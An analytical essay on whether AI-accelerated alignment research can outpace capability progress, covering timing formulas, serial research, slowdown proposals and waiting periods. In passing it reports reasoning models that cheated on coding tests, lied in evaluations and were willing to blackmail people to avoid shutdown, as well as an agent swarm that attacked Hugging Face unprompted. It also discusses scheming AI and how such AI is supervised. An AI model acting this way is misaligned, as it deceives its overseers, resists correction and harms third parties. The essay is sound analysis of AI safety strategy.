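Researchers also need time to apply what they learn. If a method works only when developers train a new model with it, and training takes three months, then anything discovered in the last three months comes too late. So equal speed-ups to capability and alignment research cancel out only if developers can use new results at once. Otherwise, the faster world is more dangerous. If three years of capability progress are left and both kinds of research go twice as fast, that progress takes 18 months. Researchers can use 15 of them, in which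 they do two and a half years' worth of useful work. If both go ten times as fast, researchers have about 18 usable days and do half a year's worth.

Leike drew a more hopeful conclusion from slow training. An AI that could do alignment research might well find ways to make training more efficient, but when he spoke in 2023, large training runs usually took a few months. People could keep using the AI for alignment until the next model was ready. This means T can't shrink almost to nothing as long as dangerous capability requires a new large training run. The argument doesn't apply if developers can reach dangerous capability by improving a model they already have.

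### Crossing the useful range too fast

Carlsmith worries that developers may move too fast through the range of capability where AI is useful but not yet dangerous to benefit from it. He notes that people who share this worry may put different weight on how narrow the range is, how fast capabilities advance by default, and how much developers can slow down.

D is the width of the range and c is the speed of crossing it, so the time spent inside is D/c. A wide range can therefore be less useful than a narrow one. Three years' worth of capability progress takes 3.6 months if AI makes development ten times faster, while one year's worth takes a full year if AI doesn't change the speed of development. A company can't work out how long it has just from how much more capable its systems can become before they are dangerous.

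Guesses about the length of this period vary widely. One participant in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* expected five to ten years or more of useful alignment work from systems that were superhuman at it but not yet deceptive. An Open Philanthropy researcher was less hopeful in 2023, and thought superintelligence would be months or years away once AI could speed up alignment research more than threefold, because AI would probably become good at alignment research and capabilities research at around the same time. The researcher thought that deliberate collective slowdowns might lengthen the period. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain.

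If AI made alignment research three times faster throughout, ten years would be enough for thirty years' worth of research, eighteen months for four and a half years' worth, and six months for a year and a half's worth. Someone who thinks six years' worth of work remains should be relaxed in the first case and alarmed in the other two. Finishing that work in eighteen months would require an average speed-up of four times over the whole period, including the early months, when AI is weakest.

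These figures are probably too generous, because an AI could become dangerous before it was superintelligent. But a threefold speed-up would also grow over time. These two corrections are in opposite directions and both could be large, so the threefold figure is even less informative without estimates of the time left and of how the speed-up will grow.

### Using quantities that nobody can measure

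The obvious objection is that nobody can measure W, D or T. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI when the value of safety research is uncertain, treats how much protection a month of safety research provides as its central unknown and states that nobody has measured it. Christiano pointed out in 2022 that it can be hard to tell what counts as progress in alignment. If researchers can't tell how much progress they made last year, they can hardly say how many years of work remain.

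This is a strong objection to using a relative threshold as a trigger that outsiders have to check, as METR checked Anthropic's fixed one. It is a much weaker objection to using the relative threshold for strategy, because a company that relies on a fixed threshold also assumes values for these quantities, without writing them down. Suppose a company plans to hand its alignment problem to AI once AI makes the research ten times faster. If it expects to have six months after that, it is betting that at most five years' worth of work will remain. If it expects two years, it is betting on at most twenty years' worth. If it has not thought about how long it will have, it is still making a bet of this kind, but nobody can tell how much work it assumes will remain.

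Someone who has no estimate of W can still use the condition by solving it for W. Suppose an AI makes alignment research ten times faster when three years of capability progress remain. If capabilities advance twice as fast as before, the plan works as long as no more than 15 years' worth of alignment work remains. The limit falls to six years' worth if they advance five times as fast, and to three if they advance ten times as fast. A company's researchers may be unable to say whether four or five years of alignment work remain, but many will have a view on whether the figure is three or fifteen. If they disagree, they would at least be disagreeing about what decides whether the plan works.

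A deeper objection is that the condition assumes danger arrives on a single date and alignment work is either finished by then or not. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* instead model two kinds of risk, one that builds up with every month a system of a given capability is in use, and one that comes with every step to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers both kinds of risk from then on, so the same work is worth more if it is done earlier. The integral above leaves this out because it measures only the total amount of work.

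This is more realistic, and it makes time more important. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* argues that people can't wait for AI to solve alignment, because in the meantime they will keep deploying it in increasingly high-stakes settings, including capability research. So developers need enough alignment at each stage as well as at the end. In the earlier example, AI doubles the pace of alignment research for a year and then multiplies it by eight for six months, which completes all six years' worth of work by the final date. But if the models in use at the end of the first year need three years' worth of work to be safe, researchers will be a year's worth short, and the later speed-up will come too late to protect anyone from those models.

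Some conclusions don't depend on measuring W and D separately. If AI speeds up alignment and capabilities equally, all that matters is whether W is larger than D, meaning that people working without AI would run out of time. Many people want to automate alignment research because they think human researchers are too slow and too few to finish it before AI becomes dangerous, so they already believe that W is larger than D. Even if an AI makes alignment research ten or a hundred times faster, they should not call it useful enough for the plan unless it speeds up capabilities by much less or someone holds capabilities back.

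## The case that no speed-up will be enough in time

Some people reject both kinds of threshold because they expect AI's help with alignment to come too late at any level of ability. There could be almost no time left when AI becomes useful, or the remaining work could include steps that no number of AI workers can speed up.

### Useful and dangerous at the same time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), holds the strongest version of this view. In the 2022 discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Christiano described Yudkowsky as confident that any AI smart enough to help with alignment will also be smart enough that it will inevitably try to kill people.

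This combines a claim about ability with a claim about motive. If the claim about ability is true, T is zero on the day AI becomes useful, because dangerous capability doesn't depend on motive. The claim about motive is that the system's aims will be wrong, so people can't rely on it to behave well during the period.

Christiano said that Yudkowsky had never really explained the view. He guessed that it came partly from expecting AI to begin improving itself explosively before it is much good at other kinds of research. AI that can do alignment research would then arrive after the explosion had started. Christiano thought it more likely that self-improvement would become critical at about the time AI overtook people at AI research. He gave roughly even odds that this would happen before the necessary alignment progress, so he did not share Yudkowsky's certainty. He also thought that related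 intuitions had held up poorly. For example, Yudkowsky had expected it to be hard to get AI to understand the relevant parts of human language, and it turned out not to be.

Leike (2026) reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude models were writing almost all the research code at Anthropic, where he now leads the alignment science team, and doing most of the reading of transcripts of model behaviour. These models helped with alignment research and did not take control from anyone, so Yudkowsky's claim is false if it covers every kind of help.

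A defender can reply that only help with the hard parts counts, such as finding the ideas that current methods lack. That is reasonable, but the defender has to say in advance which work would count, since otherwise no AI, however useful, could be evidence against the claim. A fair test would be whether AI can spend a year or so producing alignment ideas that leading researchers adopt and find to work, while safety tests show that it still couldn't seize control. If the tests showed that AI could seize control and it had not yet contributed any such ideas, Yudkowsky would look right.

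Participants in the 2022 discussion also disagreed about deception. One was reassured that language models had shown no warning signs. Another objected that a deceptive model wouldn't show any, because deception means hiding them. A third expected models to be bad liars before they became good ones, and compared the AI of the time to a four-year-old telling a first lie. Leike's account of 2025 fits this third view. Several heavily trained reasoning models cheated on coding tests or lied at high rates in evaluations, and most were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Developers noticed and reduced the problem in later models. This doesn't rule out a good liar among those later models, but it suggests that bad aims aren't fully hidden when they first appear.

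### When both kinds of research speed up together

A more modest argument doesn't assume that AI is hostile. People do most of the work on a task until AI is about as good at it as they are, and then AI takes over. When that happens in AI research, capabilities begin to advance extremely fast. Alignment research is so similar technically that AI will probably take it over at about the same time. So by the time AI can do the hard parts of alignment, capabilities will already be advancing extremely fast.

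Under the formula from the last section, T = D/c, three years' worth of capability progress would take 11 days if AI made it a hundred times faster. An equal speed-up in alignment research would offset this in theory, but nobody can train a series of models, study each one and act on the findings in 11 days. The argument about timing therefore depends heavily on how much alignment work has to be done one step after another.

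It also assumes that automation happens all at once, when AI may take over gradually. If AI did half the work in both alignment and capabilities research, each could go up to twice as fast. Alignment researchers would then get substantial help before the explosion, although danger would also come sooner. Transformer doubts that partial help is worth much in a race, because it may not speed up safety research enough to catch up with capabilities. It places current tools at the lowest of four levels of automation described by the researchers Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton, where programs designed by people partly automate a range of tasks.

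Hardware needs could also slow capabilities research more than alignment research. Explosive progress in capabilities may require enormous training runs, while some alignment work is mostly thinking and needs much less computing power. A leading company could use its AI labour for alignment in the meantime. However, both points depend on the company wanting to put alignment first, and a company under pressure from competitors may not.

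Carlsmith gives a reason to think capability research will be slower to automate than it looks. Models already cheat on the kind of coding tasks that make up capability research, and an AI that flatters its users might endorse a bad plan for building the next system. Companies therefore have to solve some of the same problems of judging AI work that alignment research faces before they can automate capability research, and they have a strong commercial interest in doing so.

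Carlsmith finds this only partly reassuring, because a company can restart a training run that cheating has ruined but may not get a second chance if cheating ruins the safety argument for a powerful system. A reader's comment on his essay argues further that capability research may be easier to automate because its researchers can always recover from failure and try again, and that no amount of effort put into automating alignment would change this. AI would then take over alignment research later than capability research, which is worse than the pessimists' scenario, where it takes over both at the same time.

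Companies could look for evidence of this by checking their own records for how often staff have to discard or redo a model's capability work and its alignment work. If both rates fell together over several generations of models, that would support a simultaneous takeover, but if only the rate for capability work fell, that would support the commenter's view.

### The ordering error

Another objection is that handing alignment research to AI requires the trustworthy AI that the research is meant to produce. A company that already has such a system has apparently solved the problem, and a company without one has no reason to believe the AI's results.

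This argument would be decisive if the company needed as much trust at the start as at the end, but Leike argues that it doesn't. His plan starts with a model about as good as people at alignment research, and researchers could read and understand what it was doing because it would be working in their own field.

The strength of this objection depends on how much of W people have to finish before they can trust AI help. Suppose 12 years' worth of work remains, and AI makes it ten times faster once people can rely on it. If people have to do the first two years' worth before then, the other ten take one more year, and the work is finished in three years. If they have to do the first eleven, the last year's worth takes about five weeks, and AI has saved less than one year out of twelve.

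Carlsmith expects the smaller figure for reasons to do with scheming, in which an AI pretends to cooperate while working towards power for itself. A schemer has to understand its own situation, plan ahead and have long-term goals. Carlsmith doubts that alignment research requires all of this, since a system could work on limited tasks with short-term targets. He also discusses the opposing view, "if science then scheming", which holds that any AI capable of serious science will start to ask itself what it really wants and then turn against people. He points out that this view implies strong predictions about what science people will be able to do with AI that isn't scheming. Each advance at the level of top scientists from an AI that shows no sign of scheming under close inspection therefore makes the view less plausible.

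If the available AI did scheme, people might still get useful research from it in areas where they can check results by experiment. Carlsmith calls this scary and would first look for a different plan, such as slowing down.

Honest AI researchers could also be less trustworthy than Leike's comparison with people suggests. Bowkis and colleagues point out that errors by AI agents with the same weights, data and training may be more correlated than people's errors. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* argues that human science doesn't depend on each scientist having excellent judgment, because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. But a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake and then approve it in review. The company would need an independent check on them, and building it is part of the work that comes before the speed-up.

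### Work that has to happen in order

Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, argues that a lot of alignment work consists of steps that have to follow one another, like the chain of ten experiments in the last section. Nate Soares, who was running MIRI when he wrote the essay, distinguishes parallel labour, which many people can do side by side, from serial labour, which takes a long time however many people are available. He illustrates the difference with a toy model in which aligning an AI as capable as people takes 1,000 person-years of research:

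- 900 person-years consist of separate five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time.
- The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of the four in less than that.

If one person works on each of the four long pieces and everyone else does the parallel work, the calendar time is as follows.

| Researchers | Parallel work finished after | Everything finished after |
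|---|---|---|
| 22 | 50 years | 50 years |
| 40 | 25 years | 25 years |
| 184 | 5 years | 25 years |
| 100,000 | 5 years | 25 years |

Going from 22 researchers to 40 halves the time. Beyond that, more researchers finish the parallel part sooner, but the whole job still takes 25 years. (Soares thinks the parallel part would more realistically take 1,800 people ten years, with only a tenth of them doing the job correctly, and only half the time.)

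The serial part is just a tenth of the labour in this model, yet it determines the date. This is a problem for one of Leike's more hopeful points. He writes that his team spends only a very small fraction of its alignment time deciding which research is worth doing, so AI that does all the engineering would help enormously even if it had poor judgment. It would certainly help, but if each of those decisions has to wait for the results of the one before, they can limit how fast the whole field moves even though they take little time.

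Soares uses the model to argue against colleagues who justify research that advances capabilities by saying that it advances alignment more. Suppose human-level AI is 26 years away. A project that brings it forward by two years leaves 24, which is one year too few for the longest chain of steps, even if the project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. The project looks very worthwhile if one counts only the work done. A relative threshold therefore has to require that both the total work and the longest chain of steps fit into the time left.

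Soares draws his evidence for long chains from the history of mathematics and physics. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity, or rebuilt algebraic geometry as Alexander Grothendieck did, without spending years rethinking the basic concepts. Fields also tend to form around subtly bad concepts, which a later generation has to replace. If alignment has to go through this three times, five years won't be enough, however many people join. He expects a handful of years at best once early human-level AI exists. He considers studying how existing systems behave the most parallel work, and developing a theory of minds and optimisation the most serial.

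Readers of the essay objected that these examples are nearly all theoretical, and that engineering work is much easier to divide among people, as rapid technical progress in wartime shows. Someone replied in the essay's defence that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle. Once somebody knows that, huge numbers of engineers could work on it in parallel.

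Carlsmith is sceptical that so much depends on pure theory. He asks how much of the research behind rockets and nuclear reactors couldn't be tested by experiment or mathematics. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could check its predictions. This is a good answer to the worry that nobody will be able to judge conceptual work, but it doesn't show that the work can be quick. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea for general relativity to the finished theory.

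Another reader questioned whether alignment needs a complete theory. Researchers might develop a craft of alignment good enough for the systems of the day, then use those systems to extend the craft to the next generation, which the reader called "alignment escape velocity". This would divide the long chain into short stretches, each of which only has to be ready before the next generation of AI. It works only if the craft stays ahead of capabilities, and the reader thought that would probably require an agreement not to build AI more powerful than people know how to align.

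### Workers who think faster

The best reply to Soares is probably that AI can think faster than people, so it can shorten a chain in a way that adding more people can't. In *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, Finnveden (2023) expects that developers will probably be able to run hundreds of thousands of AI systems less capable than people before anyone has a broadly superhuman one. Finnveden also expects each system to think 10 to 100 times faster than a person, so 25 years of pure thought would take between three months and two and a half years.

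It applies only to the thinking, though. If a chain contains H years of human thought and E years of waiting for experiments and training runs, and AI thinks s times faster than people, the chain takes

H/s + E years.

Suppose 20 of Soares's 25 years are spent thinking and five are spent waiting for experiments. AI that thinks ten times faster would finish in seven years, and AI that thinks a hundred times faster would finish in 5.2. Beyond that, faster thinking saves almost no time, and only faster or fewer experiments would help.

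Speed also doesn't make up for a lack of ability. A system that can't find the right concept in a year may not find it in a hundred, and the fast workers Finnveden describes are less capable than people. When a field needs newcomers who see the problem differently, copies of one model may be especially unlikely to fill that role, though new generations of models might do better.

Capability research also has serial steps, such as a series of large training runs. One reader asked Soares whether building human-level AI has the same serial structure as aligning it, and suspected he thought few or no serial steps remained in building it. If developers can reach dangerous capability by scaling up what they already have, they have few serial steps left, and alignment research risks finishing too late even if it needs only a modest number. If developers also need a few deep new ideas, the two fields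 are more evenly matched.

Researchers often can't tell beforehand which work is serial, but they could find out by adding workers. A problem is mostly parallel if a team of AI researchers solves it much sooner than a team a tenth its size, but if the larger team takes just as long, the problem involves steps that must be done in order. Companies that already experiment with automated researchers could run this comparison on several alignment problems, and the results would be better evidence about Soares's claim than further examples from the history of physics.

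### How much work is left

All public views on the size of W are judgments rather than measurements, and people often disagree because they accept different levels of risk, which changes how much work is needed. Yudkowsky says, in a passage quoted in a reply to Soares, that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports a much stricter standard from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that companies need to make AI "millions of times safer" to reach the level of risk that people accept from nuclear reactors. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment makes no further progress. If he is right,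 current methods may already meet Yudkowsky's standard, though they are still very far from Russell's. Yudkowsky himself thinks that current methods are nowhere near meeting his standard.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso is among the most optimistic. He left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He considers alignment much easier than expected because people can fail at it many times and learn from their mistakes. He argues that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because new models cost a great deal of capital, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been extremely smooth.

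If he is right, W could be large and people could still get through it by trial and error. The number of attempts would depend on how many generations of models come before dangerous capability. Faster development doesn't necessarily reduce that number, but it leaves less time to understand each failure before the next model arrives. A model far more capable than its predecessor, or a failure that its developer couldn't undo, would be strong evidence against his view. A long run of mistakes that developers caught and corrected in increasingly powerful systems would support it.

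Leike agrees that developers can improve their safeguards step by step, but he doesn't conclude that the problem is easy. His best evidence of progress comes from automated auditing, in which one AI tries to make another misbehave by putting it in situations such as an imminent shutdown, and a third judges the result. By this measure, which he calls very imperfect, Anthropic's models became much better aligned over six months of 2025. Fairly simple additions to their training reduced one kind of misbehaviour to essentially zero.

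All of this was alignment "on easy mode", he writes, because people can still understand what the models produce. His team also spent much of 2025 on supervising AI at difficult tasks without clear right answers, but it made little progress and doesn't really know why. Since one part of the work went quickly and another hardly moved in the same year at the same company, it is unwise to estimate W by extending the recent rate of progress.

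Other researchers make a similar distinction between current models and systems smarter than people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned, but he told Transformer that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has found that basic methods of using AI to supervise AI work better than he expected, but he still expects a lot to break once models are far beyond human ability.

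Researchers can test part of this before such models exist. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. The physicists would be supervising work they can't judge directly, much as everyone would be with a superhuman system. There would be reason to lower estimates of W if such tests regularly succeeded across several fields, and to raise them if the tests repeatedly failed. The evidence would be partial, because an AI trying to deceive its supervisors would be harder to supervise.

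Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who studies the inner workings of neural networks, drew a scale of how difficult AI safety might be. It runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP in between, in order of difficulty. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and it has been unanswered since 1971.

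The scale is useful for comparing opinions, but it combines how much work alignment takes with how that work can be divided. Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its peak and put astronauts on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. If alignment is like that, Finnveden's hundreds of thousands of AI workers could supply most of the labour the field lacks. Far fewer people have worked on P versus NP, but 400,000 more mathematicians would probably not have settled it in eight years, because the missing piece seems to be an idea. AI could therefore help enormously with a problem the size of Apollo but hardly at all with a much smaller one that requires a new way of thinking. Steam engines became safe after many boilers had exploded, and Garriga-Alonso's hopes depend on AI failures being similarly survivable.

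The most recent judgment comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. He and his colleagues don't believe that people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. If AI made that research four times as fast on average, more than two years of remaining calendar time would equal more than eight years of research without AI's help.

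Researchers might find a method that works before they have good grounds to believe that it does, and Lifland's estimate includes the time needed for both because he specifies "with high confidence". His estimate should fall if independent teams began to agree on safety arguments for new models and those arguments held up as the models became more capable. It should rise if the arguments made for each generation of models kept failing for the next. For now, he expects the work to take longer than even America's lead over China would allow, so he looks to an international agreement to provide the additional years.

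## The case for treating the time left as a choice

An international agreement like the one Lifland wants would give researchers more time to use the AI they have. A system too slow to finish the work in time without the agreement might be fast enough with it, even though the agreement would not make the system any better at alignment research. Lawmakers, people who run AI companies and people who control the supply of chips can all change T. Anyone who judges usefulness against the time left therefore has to say what they expect those people to do.

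Some forecasters already make their dates conditional on no deliberate slowdown. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 "without any slowdown interventions". The forecasts in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) likewise hold "absent any pacing", where pacing means deliberately slowing capability progress. According to the same post, the AI Futures Project's median date for AI that outperforms top experts is July 2027.

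Suppose AI becomes dangerous at that point, seven months after the start of December 2026. An AI that made alignment research four times as fast would finish 28 months' worth of work by then. Lifland has modelled a policy that would delay this level of AI by 3.5 to 5 months, which would let the same AI finish 42 to 48 months' worth. If 36 months' worth of work remained, the AI would be useful enough only with the policy.

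Averaging over the possible policies to get an expected time left can be badly misleading. Suppose ten years of alignment work remain and AI makes it four times as fast, so that researchers need two and a half years. Suppose also that a slowdown agreement is as likely as not, and that it would leave five years instead of six months. The expected time left is two years and nine months, which appears to be enough. But researchers finish only if the agreement is made, and otherwise complete just two of the ten years' worth of work.

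Publishing an average across policies can also make that average wrong. Officials who hear that AI is useful enough may see less need for a slowdown, even if the claim is true only because people expect one. Stating the result separately for each policy is safer.

A government can choose more of T than a single company can, because it can restrain every company in its territory. A company that stops on its own has only the time until a less careful competitor catches up.

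### Spending a lead on alignment

Finnveden worked out in 2023 how much research a developer could do in that time. He imagines a cautious coalition of companies or countries with a lead of X months, meaning its competitors need X months to reach its current level of technology. The coalition leaks nothing and advances as fast as its competitors until going further would pose a significant risk of AI takeover. Then it stops advancing capabilities and moves all its effort to alignment. If competitors don't stop at the same point, T is X months from the day the coalition stops.

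The rest of the model is a calculation about tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write:

- The coalition has trained its AI for a year on a quarter of all the AI chips that existed in early 2023. The same chips can then run enough copies of it to produce about 23 million tokens a second.
- It takes 100 tokens to make as much progress on alignment as a human researcher makes in one second. The copies together therefore do 230,000 researcher-seconds of work every second.
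- Each copy produces 50 tokens a second, and ten copies working side by side act as one researcher. They need a fifth of a second to produce 100 tokens, so they work five times as fast as a person. They also work 24 hours a day instead of eight, which makes 15 months' worth of work in a month.

Finnveden concludes that each month of lead is worth 15,000 human researchers working for 15 months.

The footnote with this calculation contains a slip. It gives the total as 600 billion tokens per second, and dividing that by 15 would produce 40 billion researchers. The correct figure is 230,000 researcher-seconds per second, which divided by 15 does give about 15,000. (The 600 billion is roughly the number of researcher-seconds in a month, so Finnveden probably copied down a figure from another step.)

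The division also gives a result three times too low, because the longer working day is counted in the 15 but not in the 230,000. Each researcher takes ten copies running at 50 tokens a second, or 500 tokens a second in total, so 23 million tokens a second are enough for 46,000 researchers, each doing 15 months' work in a month.

The uncertainty about the 100 tokens matters much more than either correction. Finnveden says he "more-or-less made up" that number. If the real number is 1,000, the coalition gets a tenth as much research, and if it is 10, ten times as much. A reader of the post added that an AI needing 1,000 tokens or more would be much harder to develop, because it would have to write so much before anyone could judge its performance. Finnveden also notes that some research tasks will be much harder for AI than others, so a single exchange rate between tokens and human effort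 is unrealistic.

The 15 months may matter more than the 15,000 researchers. In Soares's toy model, some of the work consists of sequential steps that take 25 years however many people join in. If those steps were all thinking, AI working at Finnveden's speed would need 20 months to finish them, and a coalition with a three-month lead would get through less than four years' worth. Finnveden thinks a larger and faster training run could provide chips for a hundred times as many researchers, but that would not shorten the sequence. Human supervision could lengthen it, since he expects research to slow down if people have to approve each step.

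A lead is also hard to keep. The coalition loses all of it at once if someone steals its models. It may also have to sell access to them to pay for training, and selling access tends to reveal how the models were made. Finnveden explains that the coalition keeps its lead only if it moves as fast as its competitors will move when they reach its level. If they will use AI to speed up capability research, the coalition has to do so first, and the plan depends on it recognising when this becomes too dangerous and stopping then.

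### When to slow down

Finnveden's coalition holds back only at the end, which is an extreme version of the late slowdown that follows from Carlsmith's sweet spot. Suppose developers can hold back for six months in total. Doing so when AI makes alignment research six times as fast gains them three years' worth of work, compared with about seven months' worth when AI makes it only 1.2 times as fast.

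Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, reasons similarly about the past in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. People proposed a pause as early as 2023, but he says it made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Studying alignment on the models of the time felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight, and believes that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment.

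The six-month example assumes a fixed amount of restraint, but Carlsmith allows that restraint may grow with practice. An early slowdown could also let developers start building the means to check on one another, and lead people to consider policies that nobody took seriously before. If a one-month early pause led to a treaty that later provided a year, it would gain far more time than it used, even if AI was no help during that month. For similar reasons, Lifland wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal to China that the United States is serious about a deal.

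Carlsmith also distrusts promises to slow down at the last moment, when a company has built up momentum. Anthropic's record is mixed. In February it dropped its pledge to stop training, but in November it delayed a training run although no rule or incident forced it to.

Nobody can time a late slowdown precisely either. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues against an absolute pause for this reason. A pause that comes too early stops development when extra time would help safety work only a little, and it also keeps people from learning when extra time would help more. The author prefers measures that can be adjusted, such as a limit that rises at a chosen rate or a tax that regulators can raise and lower.

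It seems sensible for developers to prepare for a slowdown early but save most of the slowdown itself until AI is useful. Building and testing the means to slow down takes little time and is hard to do in a hurry. A long slowdown is expensive, and it is worth more once AI is useful. If AI turns out to be useful only when it is already dangerous, as Yudkowsky expects, this division doesn't help, and the whole slowdown has to come before that point.

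### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that 1,386 of them had signed by September, including Amodei, Pachocki and Leike. Their main request was that the US government support work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They were concerned that industry and governments might need that option, that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

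Amodei went further in September and wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

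Writing about pacing in mid-November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". He wrote that it is easy to favour pacing and much harder to defend one of the many flawed ways of doing it. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, is more specific. He sets out five principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit, but still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

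Under the speed limit, a company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using that model to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's comparison with a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running away.

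During the wait, the company could continue its capability research with the model it already had. Amodei's wording of the rule would also let it use the new model for alignment research immediately. For 60 to 90 days, alignment researchers would then have a better assistant than capability researchers. This would raise the alignment speed-up relative to the capability speed-up, as well as delay danger. The size of this advantage depends on whether anyone can keep the two kinds of research separate. A model that designs better ways to train honesty may produce ideas that also make the next model more capable.

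Anthropic has started to follow a weaker version of the rule. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the company's commitment to wait 14 days, "as an experiment", after training each model that advances the frontier. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January at the earliest, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text.

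### How much time the waits would buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of these measures using its model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland reports results for two milestones, full automation of AI research and automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock ran the group's model up to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
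|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |

Each of Lifland's figures is the median of a wide range of outcomes. The figures for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. January was only a month away when Amodei published his outline, and his rule covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company that improved its models in many small steps might never have to wait, unless regulators added the steps together. The figures for the 14-day wait assume that developers maintain it throughout the acceleration, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

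Each wait delays developers by less than its full length, because research continues with the previous model. Häggström, who thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. If all capability research stopped during each wait, six waits would add 84 days. Gould and Bostock's model estimates that superintelligence would be delayed by 37 days, which they explain by saying that the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

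The delays grow from one milestone to the next, probably because progress speeds up. Doing without the newest model for two months makes little difference while models improve slowly, but it matters more when they improve fast, because a two-month-old model is then a much worse assistant. A waiting period therefore slows development most when development is fastest, which is when alignment researchers most need the time.

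Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining does much less by this measure. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small mainly because research and development continue while the big run waits. Staff and existing models can keep testing new methods and improving current models, and the run then starts with whatever they have learned. Anthropic goes without the new model's help for six more weeks, but that help is only a small part of its progress over that time. Losing two or three days out of 42 is like doing research 5 to 7 percent more slowly for six weeks. The delay also happens only once, while a waiting period applies to each new model.

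However, Anthropic gains more from the pause than extra days before dangerous capability. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the alignment of the next model and the security protecting its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The pause gives it six weeks to prepare for that model, even if later and more dangerous models arrive almost on schedule. A reader of the post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If so, the move could matter more than the delay, because it slows capabilities research and speeds up alignment and safety research for as long as those researchers stay.

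None of these measures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock say this of the 60-day wait, whose 126 days are about a third of a year. If AI made alignment research five times as fast during those days, researchers would gain about 21 months' worth of work. How much that would help depends on whether two years' worth of work remains or twenty. Larger delays are possible in principle. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of companies' computing power would create a year's delay, though they expect even that to be too little to prevent an AI takeover.

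### Rivals who keep going

The most common objection is that a country or company that slows down will hand its lead to someone else. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the United States slowed down by more than that lead over China and China didn't slow down, Chinese developers would reach the edge first, and T would depend on how careful they were. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that an authoritarian government could use such a lead to gain permanent dominance, and thinks people who favour restraint are too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

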